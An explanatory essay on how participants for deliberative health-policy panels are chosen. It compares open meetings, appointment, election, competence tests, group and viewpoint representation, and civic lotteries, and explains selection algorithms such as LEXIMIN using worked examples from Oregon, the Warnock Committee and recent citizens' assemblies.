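The best reply appeals to the interests of people who would not have been on the panel anyway. If thirty people deliberate on behalf of tens of millions, almost everybody has to live with a result they did nothing to produce. If a prediction would give the same result a year sooner, patients who would die during that year have a strong complaint against waiting. Doctors already act on predictions when they give an unconscious patient the treatment they believe he would choose.

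But doctors do this because the patient can't answer, and they ask him when he wakes up. A health service could similarly fund the predicted choice at once and still hold the panel, which could reverse that choice. Patients would not have to wait for the discussion, and the service would find out whether the prediction was right, which would be hard to do if it never held another panel.

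## How can participants be chosen?

Even if every adult in the country has a claim to take part, only about thirty can hold a proper discussion in one room. An organiser could fill the seats by lot, invite anyone to come, appoint people, hold an election, test candidates' competence, or recruit people from particular groups or with particular views. For each method, it helps to ask who controls entry, whom the method leaves out, what it adds to the discussion, and how someone could capture it, meaning use it to get the conclusion they already wanted.

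### Open invitation

The simplest method is to announce a meeting and let anyone come. Oregon tried this in 1990. The state wanted to extend Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, to almost 120,000 more residents, and to pay for this partly by covering fewer treatments. A new commission had to rank treatments by importance, and the law required it to hold community meetings to build a consensus on values. According to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991), 1,048 people came to 47 meetings between January and March. After a slide show, they discussed in small groups which kinds of care mattered most and why.

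Anyone could attend, but the people who came were far from typical. Of those who filled in a form about themselves, 69.2% worked in health or mental health care and 67% had finished college. Only 9.4% had no health insurance and 4.4% were on Medicaid, though the programme was mainly for these two groups. If one in ten Oregon adults worked in health care, which is only a guess, health workers were about twenty times as likely to attend as other adults.

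The political scientist Jack Nagel, in *Combining Deliberation and Fair Representation in Community Health Decisions*, argues that this was predictable. Discussion takes time and effort, so the people who volunteer for it either find it easier than others do or have a stronger reason to come. Educated people are more likely to hear about a meeting and to feel confident speaking at it. Others come because their income depends on the decision, their employer sends them, or they are devoted to a cause. Even a sense of civic duty is more common among the educated. Fewer people volunteer when a method takes more time and effort, so four long workshops would probably attract an even less typical group than Oregon's two-hour meetings did.

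The turnout may have affected the conclusions. Every meeting discussed prevention and quality of life, but fewer than half discussed length of life as a value. People in Oregon City wanted "no prolongation if there is no quality of life", while half of those in Hermiston thought life was valuable in itself. Treatment for mental illness and addiction came up at about half the meetings. Nagel suspects that people who worked in those fields came in large numbers to get their services covered. The commission later recommended adding these services to the main list. The meetings were poor evidence that the public wanted this, though it may have been the right decision.

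The organisers, a charity called Oregon Health Decisions, admitted that they had failed to attract a cross-section of the public, but added that meetings with more uninsured people or Medicaid recipients had discussed much the same values. This is some reassurance about the uninsured, who made up half of the 28 people who attended in Hood River County. It means little for Medicaid recipients, because even in Columbia County, where their share was largest, they were only one of the seven people who came.

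Open meetings are useful for hearing objections that an organiser hadn't thought of. Nagel would keep them for other reasons, so that nobody feels shut out and so that officials can judge the strength of the political forces they face. But an organised group can easily dominate an open meeting by bringing enough supporters. If a discussion will influence policy, Nagel would choose the participants systematically and pay them for their time and lost earnings.

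### Appointment

The governor appointed Oregon's commission, and the law reserved its eleven seats for five doctors, a public health nurse, a social services worker and four consumers of health care. Critics complained that health professionals dominated it.

Governments often fill ethics commissions in a similar way. In 1974 the US Congress set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Two years earlier, the press had revealed that government doctors had left hundreds of black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis to study the disease. Congress required that exactly five of the commission's eleven members be people who had done research on human subjects, so researchers were a minority. The members were three doctors, two research psychologists, three lawyers, two ethicists with a background in theology, and Dorothy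 Height, the president of the National Council of Negro Women.

The Warnock Committee had sixteen members. Apart from Warnock, they included six doctors, a biologist who studied embryos, two lawyers, a theologian, social workers and the chair of a health authority.

Appointment can bring together people with the specialised knowledge to write workable rules. It can also give a commission prestige, and Dowding says that governments give weight to these bodies partly because respected people serve on them. But appointment tends to leave out the people the rules are about. For example, when the National Commission considered research in prisons, its members visited a prison in Michigan and found that most of the prisoners they interviewed wanted drug trials to continue. The commission's recommendations called for strict limits, and no prisoner had a vote on them.

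Whoever appoints the participants can choose people who are likely to agree with them. Membership rules can also give a profession control. Dowding describes a committee that advises the British government on animal experiments, where eight of the twelve members must be doctors or vets.

Even an honest choice of members can decide a close question. The Warnock Committee split nine to seven in favour of letting scientists create embryos for research. If ministers had given one of those nine seats to an opponent, the committee would have been tied. Ministers could not have predicted how a doctor or a lawyer would vote from their profession. One of the three members who opposed all research on embryos was a neurologist.

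Some organisers ask interested organisations to nominate members instead. This takes some control away from the government, but it leaves out people whom no organisation represents. John Kitzhaber, a state senator and one of the main sponsors of Oregon's plan, said that uninsured people had no voice in the matter because they neither took part nor had strong advocates. An organisation may also have interests of its own. A patients' charity that takes money from a drug company might nominate someone who wants the health service to buy that company's drug.

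### Election

In an election, voters and whoever nominates the candidates decide who takes part. The main advantage of election is that voters can remove a member who serves them badly, which they can't do to a volunteer or an appointee. Nagel mentions American programmes that let local people elect boards to spend public money, including anti-poverty boards in the 1960s.

Few people may vote for a board they have barely heard of. In Philadelphia, fewer than 3% of eligible residents voted in the first election for the anti-poverty programme. If 3% of 10,000 eligible voters took part in an election for a seat on a health panel, 151 votes would guarantee victory. A hospital with 200 employees in the area could win the seat for a candidate who promised to protect its budget.

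Elections also leave out people who can't or won't campaign, such as a man with six months to live. They fit deliberation about values awkwardly, because a candidate wins by telling voters what she thinks, but a panel member is supposed to be ready to change her mind. If she promised to support the cancer drug and the evidence persuades her to prefer nursing, she has to break her promise or ignore what she has learned. After Bristol elected Edmund Burke in 1774, he told the voters that their MP owed them his judgement and should not simply follow their opinions. He gave up his campaign for re-election in 1780, once it was clear that his votes on Irish trade and Catholic rights had lost him their support.

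A country with a parliament already has an elected body that debates values. Nagel argues that officials should give a group of citizens a binding decision only if the group is better than the legislature at either deliberating or representing people, and not much worse at the other. An elected panel would probably deliberate more carefully than a busy parliament, but with a turnout of 3% it would hardly represent people better.

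### Who would set the test?

An organiser could also admit only people who show they are competent. *Epistocracy for Online Deliberative Bioethics* (2015) adapts Brennan's ideas to internet forums on medical ethics, without assuming they would suit a whole state. It proposes requirements that would combine "maximal inclusiveness" with informed and reasonable discussion. An online forum can aim for both because it has no fixed number of places. For example, it could give everyone the same reading and admit anyone who then passed a test on it.

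The article defends leaving people out of the forum on the grounds that the forum doesn't make law, those outside it keep their ordinary political rights, its conclusions can be revised, and everyone affected can read the reasons for them. These are important differences from taking away someone's vote. But Nagel points out that advisory groups often have a large effect on decisions despite having no formal power. If a minister nearly always follows the forum's advice, a person who fails the test has lost some real influence.

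Whoever writes the test influences who can take part. If the health service wrote one for the discussion of months and comfort, it could reasonably ask how long the drug extends life on average. But if it asked only about costs and averages, it would favour people who already think in those terms over a nurse who knows what the last weeks at home are like. The test's wording can also favour one side. In the 1980s, some supporters of embryo research used the word "pre-embryo" for the first two weeks of development, and opponents accused them of inventing it to make the research sound harmless. If a test had required the word, opponents would have had to accept a description they rejected or fail.

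It would be safer to let people on opposite sides write the test together and give each side a veto over every question. They could probably agree on questions about survival times and where the money comes from. Testing whether people are reasonable would be much harder. If a woman says that God forbids embryo research, an examiner might fail her for giving no reason that an atheist could accept. But whether people should have to give such reasons is itself a disputed question of values. A test is easiest to defend if it covers a few undisputed facts and people can retake it as often as they like.

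### When a group needs its own members

None of these methods guarantees that people with the disease will be in the room. Someone else could speak for them, as a lawyer speaks for a client, and might do it more skilfully. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999), the political scientist Jane Mansbridge asked when a group needs descriptive representation, which means representation by people who share its characteristics or experience. She identified four conditions:

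- Members of the group mistrust outsiders, so they don't speak freely to a representative who isn't one of them.
- The group's interests on the issue are not yet clear, so nobody can simply tell an outsider what to argue for.
- Other people have long treated the group as unfit to rule, and seeing its members in office helps to change that.
- Past discrimination has made the group doubt that the institution's decisions are legitimate.

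The first two conditions affect the quality of the discussion. After Tuskegee, black patients had good reason to mistrust a commission made up only of white researchers. The second condition matters most when something unexpected comes up. In 1993 the US Senate considered renewing a patent on an emblem that included a Confederate flag. Few senators had thought about it, and no party had campaigned on it. Carol Moseley Braun, then the only black senator, objected and lost the first vote 52 to 48. After she explained what the flag meant to the descendants of slaves, she won a later vote 75 to 25.

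People with an illness may also know things about it that others get wrong. In the telephone survey that Oregon ran alongside its meetings, people who had experienced trouble breathing rated it as less bad than people who had not. The Oregon Health Services Commission notes that other studies have found the same pattern. Those who had lived with the problem may have judged it more accurately, or they may just have adjusted to it, but a panel without them would not hear about the difference.

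Mansbridge recommended descriptive representation only where such conditions hold, because she thought it also has drawbacks. One is that people may treat a single member as speaking for the whole group, as if all women or all patients wanted the same thing. Suppose 70% of patients with the disease prefer nursing and 30% prefer the drug. A panel with one randomly chosen patient has a 30% chance of hearing only the minority view, and it will hear no disagreement among patients. With three patients, the chance that both views are present is 1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³, or 63%, and with five it is 83%.

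If only one patient takes part, the organiser can choose someone convenient. Including several patients makes this harder, and no single patient has to speak for all the others. But groups contain smaller groups, such as older patients or patients who live alone, and there is no rule for how finely to divide them. Nagel cites research showing that people of lower status have less influence in mixed groups, so a few seats may not be enough for poorer patients. He suggests also holding separate meetings of eight to twelve people from the groups most affected.

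### Representing viewpoints

*Discursive Representation* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2008) proposes choosing participants for the viewpoints they express. Dryzek and Niemeyer call these viewpoints discourses, meaning shared ways of understanding an issue, with assumptions about what matters and who is able to act. Their opening example is the singer Bono, who has said that he represents many people in Africa although they never asked him to. They think his statement makes more sense if he represents a discourse about Africa, in which its people are victims of an unjust world and have a claim on the conscience of the rich.

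A discussion needs to include every important argument, but it doesn't need to include each in proportion to its support. Doing so can even be harmful. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on polarisation, which suggests that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction most of its members already lean. If 27 of 30 members begin by favouring the drug, they may end up favouring it more strongly without having heard a good case for nursing. Equal numbers from each side would make this less likely.

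To find the viewpoints, researchers can use a technique called Q methodology. They collect statements from public debate, usually several dozen, and ask people to rank them from those they most agree with to those they most disagree with. A statistical analysis then finds groups of people whose rankings are similar, and combines each group's rankings into one typical ranking. The researchers look for a person whose own ranking is very close to one viewpoint and not to the others. In this invented example there are only five statements:

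| Statement | Typical ranking for one viewpoint | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every extra month of life is worth having | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| Patients should choose their own treatment | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Nobody should die in avoidable pain | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| The burden on families should count | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Money should go where it does the most good | −2 | −2 | 0 |

We can measure how close Ann is to the viewpoint by multiplying each of her numbers by the typical number for the same statement and adding the results, which gives 4 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 9. A perfect match would give 10, so her correlation with the viewpoint is 0.9. Bob's total is 2 − 2 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, a correlation of 0.1. Ann would be a good choice to represent this viewpoint, and Bob would not.

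The method could help when people can't agree on who belongs to a group. Officials can include the view that the interests of foreigners or future people matter without first deciding which of those people have a claim. Dryzek and Niemeyer also think the method can represent individuals more fully, because one person may hold several viewpoints. They give the example of a government employee who prefers one party on moral grounds but votes for another to protect his job. A forum could represent both of his viewpoints. Similarly, one member could speak for the dying man's wish to live as long as possible and another for his wish to be at home. But if he has already chosen between these wishes, he may not want anyone to speak for the one he rejected.

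Whoever collects the statements can also miss a viewpoint that rarely appears in print, or bias the panel by splitting a favoured viewpoint into two so that it gets two seats. People who express a viewpoint strongly may be the least willing to reconsider it. And if the members vote, a view held by 1% of the public can count as much as one held by 60%. The method therefore seems better for making sure that a panel hears the arguments than for choosing who decides between them.

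The *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources* replaces human members with a simulated parliament whose delegates represent different moral outlooks. A real panel could use the simulation to see how much its answer depends on the mix of outlooks, though someone still has to choose the delegates.

### Comparing and combining the methods

| Method | Who controls entry | Whom it tends to leave out | What it adds | How someone could capture it |
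|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | Whoever turns up | People short of time, money or confidence | Objections nobody expected | Fill the room with supporters |
| Appointment | Ministers or nominating bodies | People with no organisation or reputation | Specialised knowledge | Appoint people who will agree |
| Election | Voters and those who nominate candidates | People who can't or won't campaign | Voters can remove members | Organise a few voters when turnout is low |
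| Competence test | Whoever writes the test | People who fail it or never try | Knowledge of basic facts | Treat disputed claims as facts |
| Seats for particular groups | Whoever lists the groups | Unlisted groups and dissenters within groups | Experience that others lack | Pick a convenient spokesperson |
| Seats for viewpoints | Whoever collects the statements | Views that no statement expresses | Arguments with few supporters | Split one viewpoint into several |
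| Civic lottery | Chance, within limits the organiser sets | People who decline the invitation | Members nobody picked for their opinions | Choose convenient quotas |

The civic lottery is the hardest of these methods to rig by picking particular people, which may partly explain why governments like it. But Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026) conclude that the ethical case for citizens' assemblies is weaker than their popularity suggests, because the most convincing argument for them applies only in a limited range of situations.

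Organisers can combine methods so that one makes up for another's faults, but this can go wrong, as it did in Oregon. The state's meetings allowed discussion but attracted the wrong mix of people. Its survey telephoned 1,001 people at random, who had to rate 31 imaginary states of health without discussing them or seeing them written down. The commission combined these ratings with data on costs and the effects of treatment, which produced a ranking so strange that one commissioner said he threw it "in the trash can". The commissioners then ranked broad categories of care, guided partly by the meetings, and used their own judgement to move 40% of the treatments up or down by at least fifty places. Although Oregon had consulted more than 2,000 people, its eleven appointed commissioners had a great deal of control over the final list.

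Nagel would have held separate, paid discussions with uninsured people and Medicaid recipients at the start, again when the commission had provisional rankings, and after the list was finished. At the last stage, participants could have said whether they would accept losing some treatments so that more people had insurance. He cites the ethicist Leonard Fleck's view that nothing would justify the programme better than poor people choosing it for themselves. A dozen people in a focus group could hardly make that choice for everyone else on Medicaid, but they could have told the commissioners which losses they found unacceptable.

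## How does a civic lottery work, and how representative is its panel?

A civic lottery, also called sortition, tries to bring a random sample of the public into one room for a discussion, which neither Oregon's survey nor its meetings managed. It usually has five stages:

1. Organisers invite thousands of people at random.
2. The people who accept form the pool, and they tell the organisers their age, sex, education and so on.
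3. The organisers set quotas, which are the smallest and largest numbers of panel members with each characteristic. A panel of 60 might need between 29 and 31 women, for example.
4. A computer draws the panel at random from the pool, within the quotas.
5. The organisers arrange replacements for members who drop out.

### Who gets a letter?

British organisers usually have no population register to draw from, so they write to addresses and let one adult in each household reply. This makes someone who lives alone about five times as likely to be selected as someone who shares a house with four other adults. People who have moved into a hospice may never see the letter.

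In Germany, municipalities hold the registers, so organisers have to choose municipalities first. They can still give everyone the same chance of getting a letter. For example, if a city of 100,000 people is ten times as likely to be chosen as a town of 10,000, and organisers send 100 letters to each municipality chosen, residents of both are equally likely to get one. Equal chances are harder to achieve when organisers also want to deal with as few municipalities as possible. Gölz and colleagues compare ways of doing this in *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), using data from the German citizens' assembly on nutrition.

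### Equal chances on paper

Suppose a health service sends 10,000 letters inviting people to join a panel on how to weigh extra months of life against comfort. Graduates are 40% of the population, but they accept more often than other people and make up two-thirds of the volunteers. A random draw of 60 volunteers would therefore select about 40 graduates and 20 others. Quotas of 24 graduates and 36 others would match the proportions in the population.

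| | Graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Share who accept | 6% | 2% |
| Pool | 240 | 120 |
| Places on the panel | 24 | 36 |
| Chance of a place for someone in the pool | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of a place for someone who got a letter | 0.6% | 0.6% |

Graduates in the pool were a third as likely as others to be selected, but they had been three times as likely to accept the invitation. A graduate's overall chance of a place was therefore 6% × 10% = 0.6%, and everyone else's was 2% × 30% = 0.6%. So everyone who got a letter had the same chance, provided that people within each group were equally likely to accept.

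Quotas would be useful even if everyone invited agreed to take part. If 40% of the population are graduates, a purely random panel of 60 would have 24 on average, but about one in twenty such panels would have fewer than 17 or more than 31. Random selection is more likely to leave out small groups entirely. If 1% of the population has some illness, a random panel of 60 has a 55% chance of including nobody with it.

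Quotas usually apply to one characteristic at a time, so a panel can meet them all and still misrepresent combinations of characteristics. A panel with 30 women and 24 graduates would meet both quotas even if all the graduates were men. Organisers could also set a quota for female graduates, but there are too many combinations to cover them all.

### Who says yes?

Average response rates are typically between 2% and 5%, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). Some assemblies have had higher rates. Climate Assembly UK, which the British parliament commissioned, sent 30,000 letters in 2019 and had about 1,750 acceptances, or nearly 6%. The German assembly on nutrition sent about 19,000 letters in 2023 and had about 2,200 acceptances, or more than 11%. For a Swiss assembly on health costs that met from November 2024 to March 2025,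 organisers contacted 22,000 people to fill 100 places, or fewer than one place for every 200 people contacted, according to *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025).

Volunteers tend to be older and better educated than the population (Flanigan and Volić, *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, 2026). To find out why people refuse, the political scientist Vincent Jacquet (2017) interviewed people who had turned down invitations to three mini-publics. He described six kinds of reason. People were busy on the dates, put family and private life first, felt they knew too little about politics, disliked speaking at public meetings, felt alienated from politics altogether, or expected politicians to ignore the panel's recommendations.

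Organisers can do something about the first of these reasons by paying people, providing childcare or meeting online in the evening. The last two are more troubling for a panel on values. If people who distrust the government don't take part, the panel will trust the government more than the public does, whatever its mix of ages and incomes.

Some evidence suggests that the usual activists do not always dominate. In 2010 the American political scientist Michael Neblo and colleagues reported that people who took little part in ordinary party politics were the most interested in deliberating. They tested this partly by inviting people to real online sessions with a member of Congress. But such a session is much less demanding than several weekends away from home, so the result may not hold for citizens' assemblies.

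A higher response rate doesn't necessarily make a panel more representative. If one group accepts at 35% and another at 5%, the pool is as skewed as it would be at 3.5% and 0.5%. Extra money or effort helps most if it attracts people who would otherwise have refused.

### When interest decides

The 0.6% in the example depended on everyone in a group being equally likely to accept. Suppose instead that half the non-graduates care a great deal about how people die, perhaps because they have nursed a parent, and 3.5% of them accept. The other half hardly think about it, and 0.5% of them accept.

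The 6,000 letters to non-graduates then bring in 105 people who care and 15 who don't. The pool still contains 120 non-graduates, and the organisers give them 36 places. On average, 31 or 32 of those places go to people who care and 4 or 5 to people who don't, although the two groups are equally large in the population. A non-graduate who gets a letter has a 1.05% chance of a place if she cares and a 0.15% chance if she doesn't. The panel matches the population exactly on education, and the organisers couldn't detect the imbalance from their records.

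Quotas can therefore correct only for characteristics that organisers measure and for others correlated with them. If people who care about the subject tend to be older, a quota on age will remove part of the imbalance. It can't correct the imbalance that remains if women of sixty who have watched a relative die badly are more likely to take part than other women of sixty.

This kind of imbalance may not always be bad. People who have thought about dying may have more to contribute, and a panel of people who didn't want to be there would probably deliberate poorly. But then the organisers should say that they have chosen interested citizens rather than a cross-section of the public.

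### Should there be quotas for opinions?

One remedy is to ask volunteers what they think and set quotas for their answers. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, say that quotas usually cover some measure of political opinion, along with age, gender, ethnicity and education. In their example, a panel of 100 is chosen for Wisconsin, where 42% of people are Democrats, 42% are Republicans and 16% are neither. The panel might need 40 to 44 members from each party and 12 to 20 undecided voters. The Swiss assembly took political orientation into account. Climate Assembly UK went further and used a national poll to set quotas for how worried its members were about climate change.

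The main argument for opinion quotas is that pools are skewed in opinion as well as in age and education. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) also makes this point. It seems odd to correct for where people live but ignore what they think about the question on the agenda. Opinion quotas also protect the panel's reputation. If nine in ten members favoured nursing from the start, drug companies and many patients could dismiss a recommendation for nursing as a foregone conclusion.

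But to set a quota for an opinion, an organiser needs a poll to estimate how common that opinion is in the population. The result depends on the wording, so whoever chooses the question influences who gets onto the panel. For example, more people will probably say yes to "Should the health service pay for drugs that give dying patients more time?" than to "Should the health service cut home nursing to pay for such drugs?"

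People can also lie about their opinions, and organisers cannot check whether a volunteer is really "not very concerned" about climate change the way they can check a date of birth. A member who knows that she was chosen as an opponent of the drug may also feel obliged to go on opposing it. Organisers can reduce this pressure by not telling members which quotas they helped to fill.

Another objection, which seems weaker, is that polls record what people think before they know much. A quota based on those opinions would partly preserve mistakes like the one most of NICE's participants started with about the budget. But if the purpose of a panel is to find out what the public would think after learning more, its members should start with the same mistakes as everyone else.

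A quota may also be impossible to fill. In the example, the quota for indifferent non-graduates would be 18, but only 15 volunteered. The organisers could expect 18 volunteers if they sent 12,000 letters instead of 10,000, but all 18 would then be certain of a place. These volunteers might also not represent other indifferent people well, since only one in 200 accepted the invitation.

Quotas on opinion are probably most useful where the public is divided into well-known camps and a good poll already exists. Without such a poll, organisers can still record volunteers' opinions before the draw and publish them, so outsiders can see which way the pool leaned.

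### Two seats and eight volunteers

After setting the quotas, organisers must choose among the panels that satisfy them, and they can do this fairly in more than one way. For example, a two-seat panel might need one woman, one man, one urban member and one rural member. The pool contains three urban women, three rural men, a rural woman called Ruth and an urban man called Umar.

An urban woman can only sit with a rural man, which allows 3 × 3 = 9 panels. Ruth can only sit with Umar, which allows one more. If each of the ten panels is equally likely, Ruth and Umar each have a 10% chance of a seat. Each of the other six people is on three of the ten panels, so each has a 30% chance.

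The organisers could instead make the lowest chance of a seat as high as possible. They would give the panel of Ruth and Umar a 25% chance and divide the other 75% equally among the other nine panels. Everyone then has a 25% chance of a seat. No lottery could raise the lowest chance above 25%, because that is the average chance when there are two seats for eight people.

The first method treats all valid panels equally, but Flanigan and colleagues prefer the second, which treats people equally. They quote the Norwegian sociologist Fredrik Engelstad, who thought equal chances were the strongest moral argument for choosing people by lot. With real quotas, though, completely equal chances are almost never possible. In the earlier example, graduates in the pool had a 10% chance of being chosen and non-graduates had 30%, and no method of drawing could have changed that.

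### The 2021 algorithm

Before 2021, organisers typically used software that picked members one at a time, choosing at random among the volunteers who seemed unlikely to make the quotas hard to fill later. It usually found a panel that met the quotas, but nobody controlled each volunteer's chance of being selected.

Flanigan and colleagues designed a replacement called LEXIMIN, which makes the lowest chance of selection in the pool as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Because there are far too many valid panels to list, it starts with a few and works out the fairest lottery among them. Then it searches for another panel that would make the lottery fairer, adds it and repeats the calculation. When no other panel would improve the lottery, it uses the lottery to draw one of the panels it has collected.

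They compared LEXIMIN with LEGACY, the program that the Sortition Foundation, a British organiser, had used until then. The data came from ten real pools in Europe and North America. These are five of them:

| Pool | Panel | Average chance | Lowest chance with LEGACY | Lowest chance with LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% or less | 2.6% |
| 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% or less | 2.4% |
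| 321 | 30 | 9.3% | 0.03% or less | 4.7% |
| 161 | 44 | 27.3% | 0.15% or less | 8.6% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% or less | 20.0% |

In nine of the ten pools, some volunteers had almost no chance of being picked by LEGACY. In a typical pool, nearly half the volunteers had a chance under LEGACY that was lower than the lowest chance anyone had under LEXIMIN.

The people whom LEGACY neglected tended to have several characteristics that were too common in the pool, as an elderly graduate might. Graduates in the example volunteered often enough to offset their lower chance of being selected from the pool, but a rough calculation by Flanigan and colleagues suggests that the neglected people could not have done so. In a typical pool, the average chance of selection was more than 100 times the lowest, so people with the lowest chance would have had to accept invitations more than 100 times as often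 as the average person. If the average person accepts 2% of the time, they would have had to accept over 200% of the time, which is impossible.

Organisers using LEXIMIN can also hold the draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the researchers turned the lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered from 000 to 999. Lottery machines then picked the panel by drawing three digits in front of an audience. Each volunteer could check her chance of being selected by looking up how many of the panels included her. A public draw lets people see that nobody interfered with it, but not whether the organisers chose sensible quotas.

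### Fair to people or fair to panels?

LEXIMIN collects only as many panels as it needs, so some people may never serve together even though the quotas allow it. In the case of Ruth and Umar, four panels are enough to give everyone a 25% chance. Ruth sits with Umar, and each urban woman is paired with a different rural man. The first urban woman could then never sit with the second rural man.

De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, developed a program that makes every valid panel equally likely instead. The idea is easy to explain to the public. Organizers could draw the right number of names from a hat and, if the names break a quota, put them back and draw again. In the example with Ruth and Umar, this would take about three attempts on average, but with a real pool it could take practically forever. The program produces the same probabilities by counting how many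 valid panels remain after each choice. For example, three of the ten valid panels include the first urban woman, so the program picks her with a probability of three in ten and then counts again.

The program could draw a panel within 20 minutes for 78 of 86 real pools. The eight pools where it failed all had at least eight quota categories. De Azevedo and Gölz also compared people's chances of being selected in 47 pools where all the methods worked. One of these methods, Goldilocks, tries to avoid both very low and very high chances.

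| Method | Lowest chance in the pool, on average | Highest chance in the pool, on average |
|---|---|---|
| LEGACY | 2.1% | 87.6% |
| Every valid panel equally likely | 3.4% | 90.9% |
| Goldilocks | 7.7% | 95.8% |
| LEXIMIN | 8.0% | 97.5% |

Making all panels equally likely is fairer to the volunteers least likely to be chosen than LEGACY was, but much less fair than LEXIMIN. With every method, at least one person in the typical pool was certain or almost certain to be chosen, usually because the quotas left the organisers little choice.

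The new program did better than LEXIMIN at representing characteristics that had no quotas. De Azevedo and Gölz took the quotas for each pool, removed one category, such as age, and checked how often each method would have met the missing quotas by chance. In many cases, none of the panels LEXIMIN had collected met them, so it could never have produced a panel with, for example, the right mix of ages. The new program always had some chance of producing such a panel, and often did.

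This is encouraging for anyone worried about values that organisers don't measure, but it helps only with the last stage, when names are drawn from the pool. If 105 of the 120 non-graduates in the pool care about how people die, any draw that ignores this will give them most of the non-graduates' places. The draw also can't include people who threw the invitation letter away.

A lottery may be able to provide both kinds of fairness. De Azevedo and Gölz also built a version that keeps each person's chance of selection under LEXIMIN, then spreads the draw over as many panels as possible. In the example with Ruth and Umar, it would keep everyone's chance at 25% but use all ten panels. In their tests, it produced panels with about 10% more distinct combinations of characteristics than LEXIMIN did, but it is slow and worked for only 48 of the 86 pools.

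Organisers routinely use software of this kind. Flanigan and Volić say Panelot, a free website run by the researchers who developed these algorithms, drew 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025. Some of those draws were probably rehearsals, because it took several decades for the main databases to record well over a thousand mini-publics. De Azevedo and Gölz are adding their program to the site.

### Lying to get in

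Anyone who understands the quotas can see how to improve her chances of selection by lying. In the pool of 240 graduates and 120 others, a graduate who says she has no degree raises her chance from 10% to almost 30%. If twenty graduates do this, they can expect to get about five of the 36 places meant for people without degrees. A campaign group could do the same to get its supporters onto a panel.

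Unequal chances of selection make lying more tempting. Baharav and Flanigan's *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) treats equal chances as a way to get fairness, resistance to manipulation and transparency together, but the result depends on which inequalities a method reduces. LEXIMIN protects the people with the lowest chances but does little about the highest, and earlier work showed that liars in a large pool could in theory make themselves almost certain of a place. A method that only limits the highest chance resists lying better, but it leaves many honest volunteers with no chance.

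Baharav and Flanigan designed Goldilocks as a compromise. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that making every valid panel equally likely resists lying as well as any method can, but only under certain assumptions about the pool. Checking documents, where possible, is a simpler defence against lying.

### When members drop out

Months can pass between the draw and the first meeting, and some members never turn up. Assos and colleagues studied records from 25 assemblies, 22 in Canada and three in the United States, and found that young people, Indigenous people, members of racial minorities, people without permanent housing and people with the least education dropped out at unusually high rates. Many of them were probably hard to recruit, so the panel loses people whom the quotas brought in.

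Suppose 5% of the graduates and 20% of the others drop out of the panel of 60. The organisers can expect to lose about one graduate and seven non-graduates. Ten reserves who match the population, four graduates and six others, would include too few non-graduates to replace the seven. A better mix would be one or two graduates and eight or nine others.

Organisers often make this adjustment by guesswork, or select a whole second panel and pay it to attend the first day. Assos and colleagues use past records to estimate how likely each member is to drop out. Their program simulates many possible sets of dropouts and picks the reserves who would best fill the gaps in the quotas on average. It also accounts for reserves who can fill several gaps at once, as a young man without a degree can for age, gender and education. On data from real assemblies, this method restored the balance better than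 the usual ones and needed fewer reserves.

The program assumes that members drop out independently, but a storm or a rail strike could keep a dozen people away at once. Gambhir and colleagues therefore do without reserves and choose an initial panel that should still be balanced after some members leave, even if the dropout estimates are wrong and people drop out together. They also let organisers limit how high or low anyone's chance of selection can be, whereas the earlier method could guarantee some people a place. Making the chances more equal is likely to leave the panel less balanced after people drop out.

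Gambhir and colleagues also found that too much caution tended to do more harm than too little. A panel designed for very unreliable estimates did worse when the estimates were good than an ordinary panel did when they were bad. But past records may mislead organisers when the subject affects who can attend. On a panel about dying, the members most likely to miss the last weekend may be those who are ill or caring for someone who is, and records from an assembly on climate change would not show that.

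## How should authority be divided between a panel, its experts and the wider public?

Even when a panel mirrors the public, people who were not drawn by lot word the question, pick the witnesses, write the briefing, run the discussion and draft the report. On a panel about extra months of life versus comfort, any of them could push the members towards one answer, perhaps without noticing. Once the panel has finished, tens of millions of people who took no part have to decide how much weight to give its conclusion.

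### From the question to the report

The wording of a question can decide part of the answer in advance. Asking "How should the health service pay for this drug?" leaves out whether it should pay at all. Organisers sometimes have good reason to set such limits. Parliament had already made net zero emissions by 2050 a legal target, so Climate Assembly UK discussed how the country should reach it, not whether it should, and the members could at least see that limit.

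A single word in a question can also limit a panel's answer, and that limit is harder to notice. In 2025, researchers led by the University of Southampton asked residents of London and Hampshire to choose priorities for research on distributed acoustic sensing, which turns fibre-optic cables into vibration detectors. Dalgleish, Mestre and colleagues (2026) report in *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* that the residents worried a good deal about surveillance but often ranked it low. Some may have taken "priority" to mean a use they would welcome, when it could also have meant a danger for researchers to study. Organisers can test a question by asking a few outsiders to explain it in their own words, and they can let panel members reword it.

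Walker (2021), in *Experts in deliberation*, distinguishes three kinds of witness: expert witnesses, who give balanced information; advocates, who argue for a side; and "experts by experience", who have lived with the problem. For the health panel, these might be a statistician, a doctor from the drug company and a widow. The chosen witnesses may favour one side, or members may mistake an advocate for a neutral expert. Walker suggests that an advisory group drawn from all sides help choose the witnesses, and that advocates remind the panel of their role. But someone also has to choose the advisory group. Roberts et al. (2022), in *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*, report that there was no detailed public account of how organisers chose experts or the people who oversaw them.

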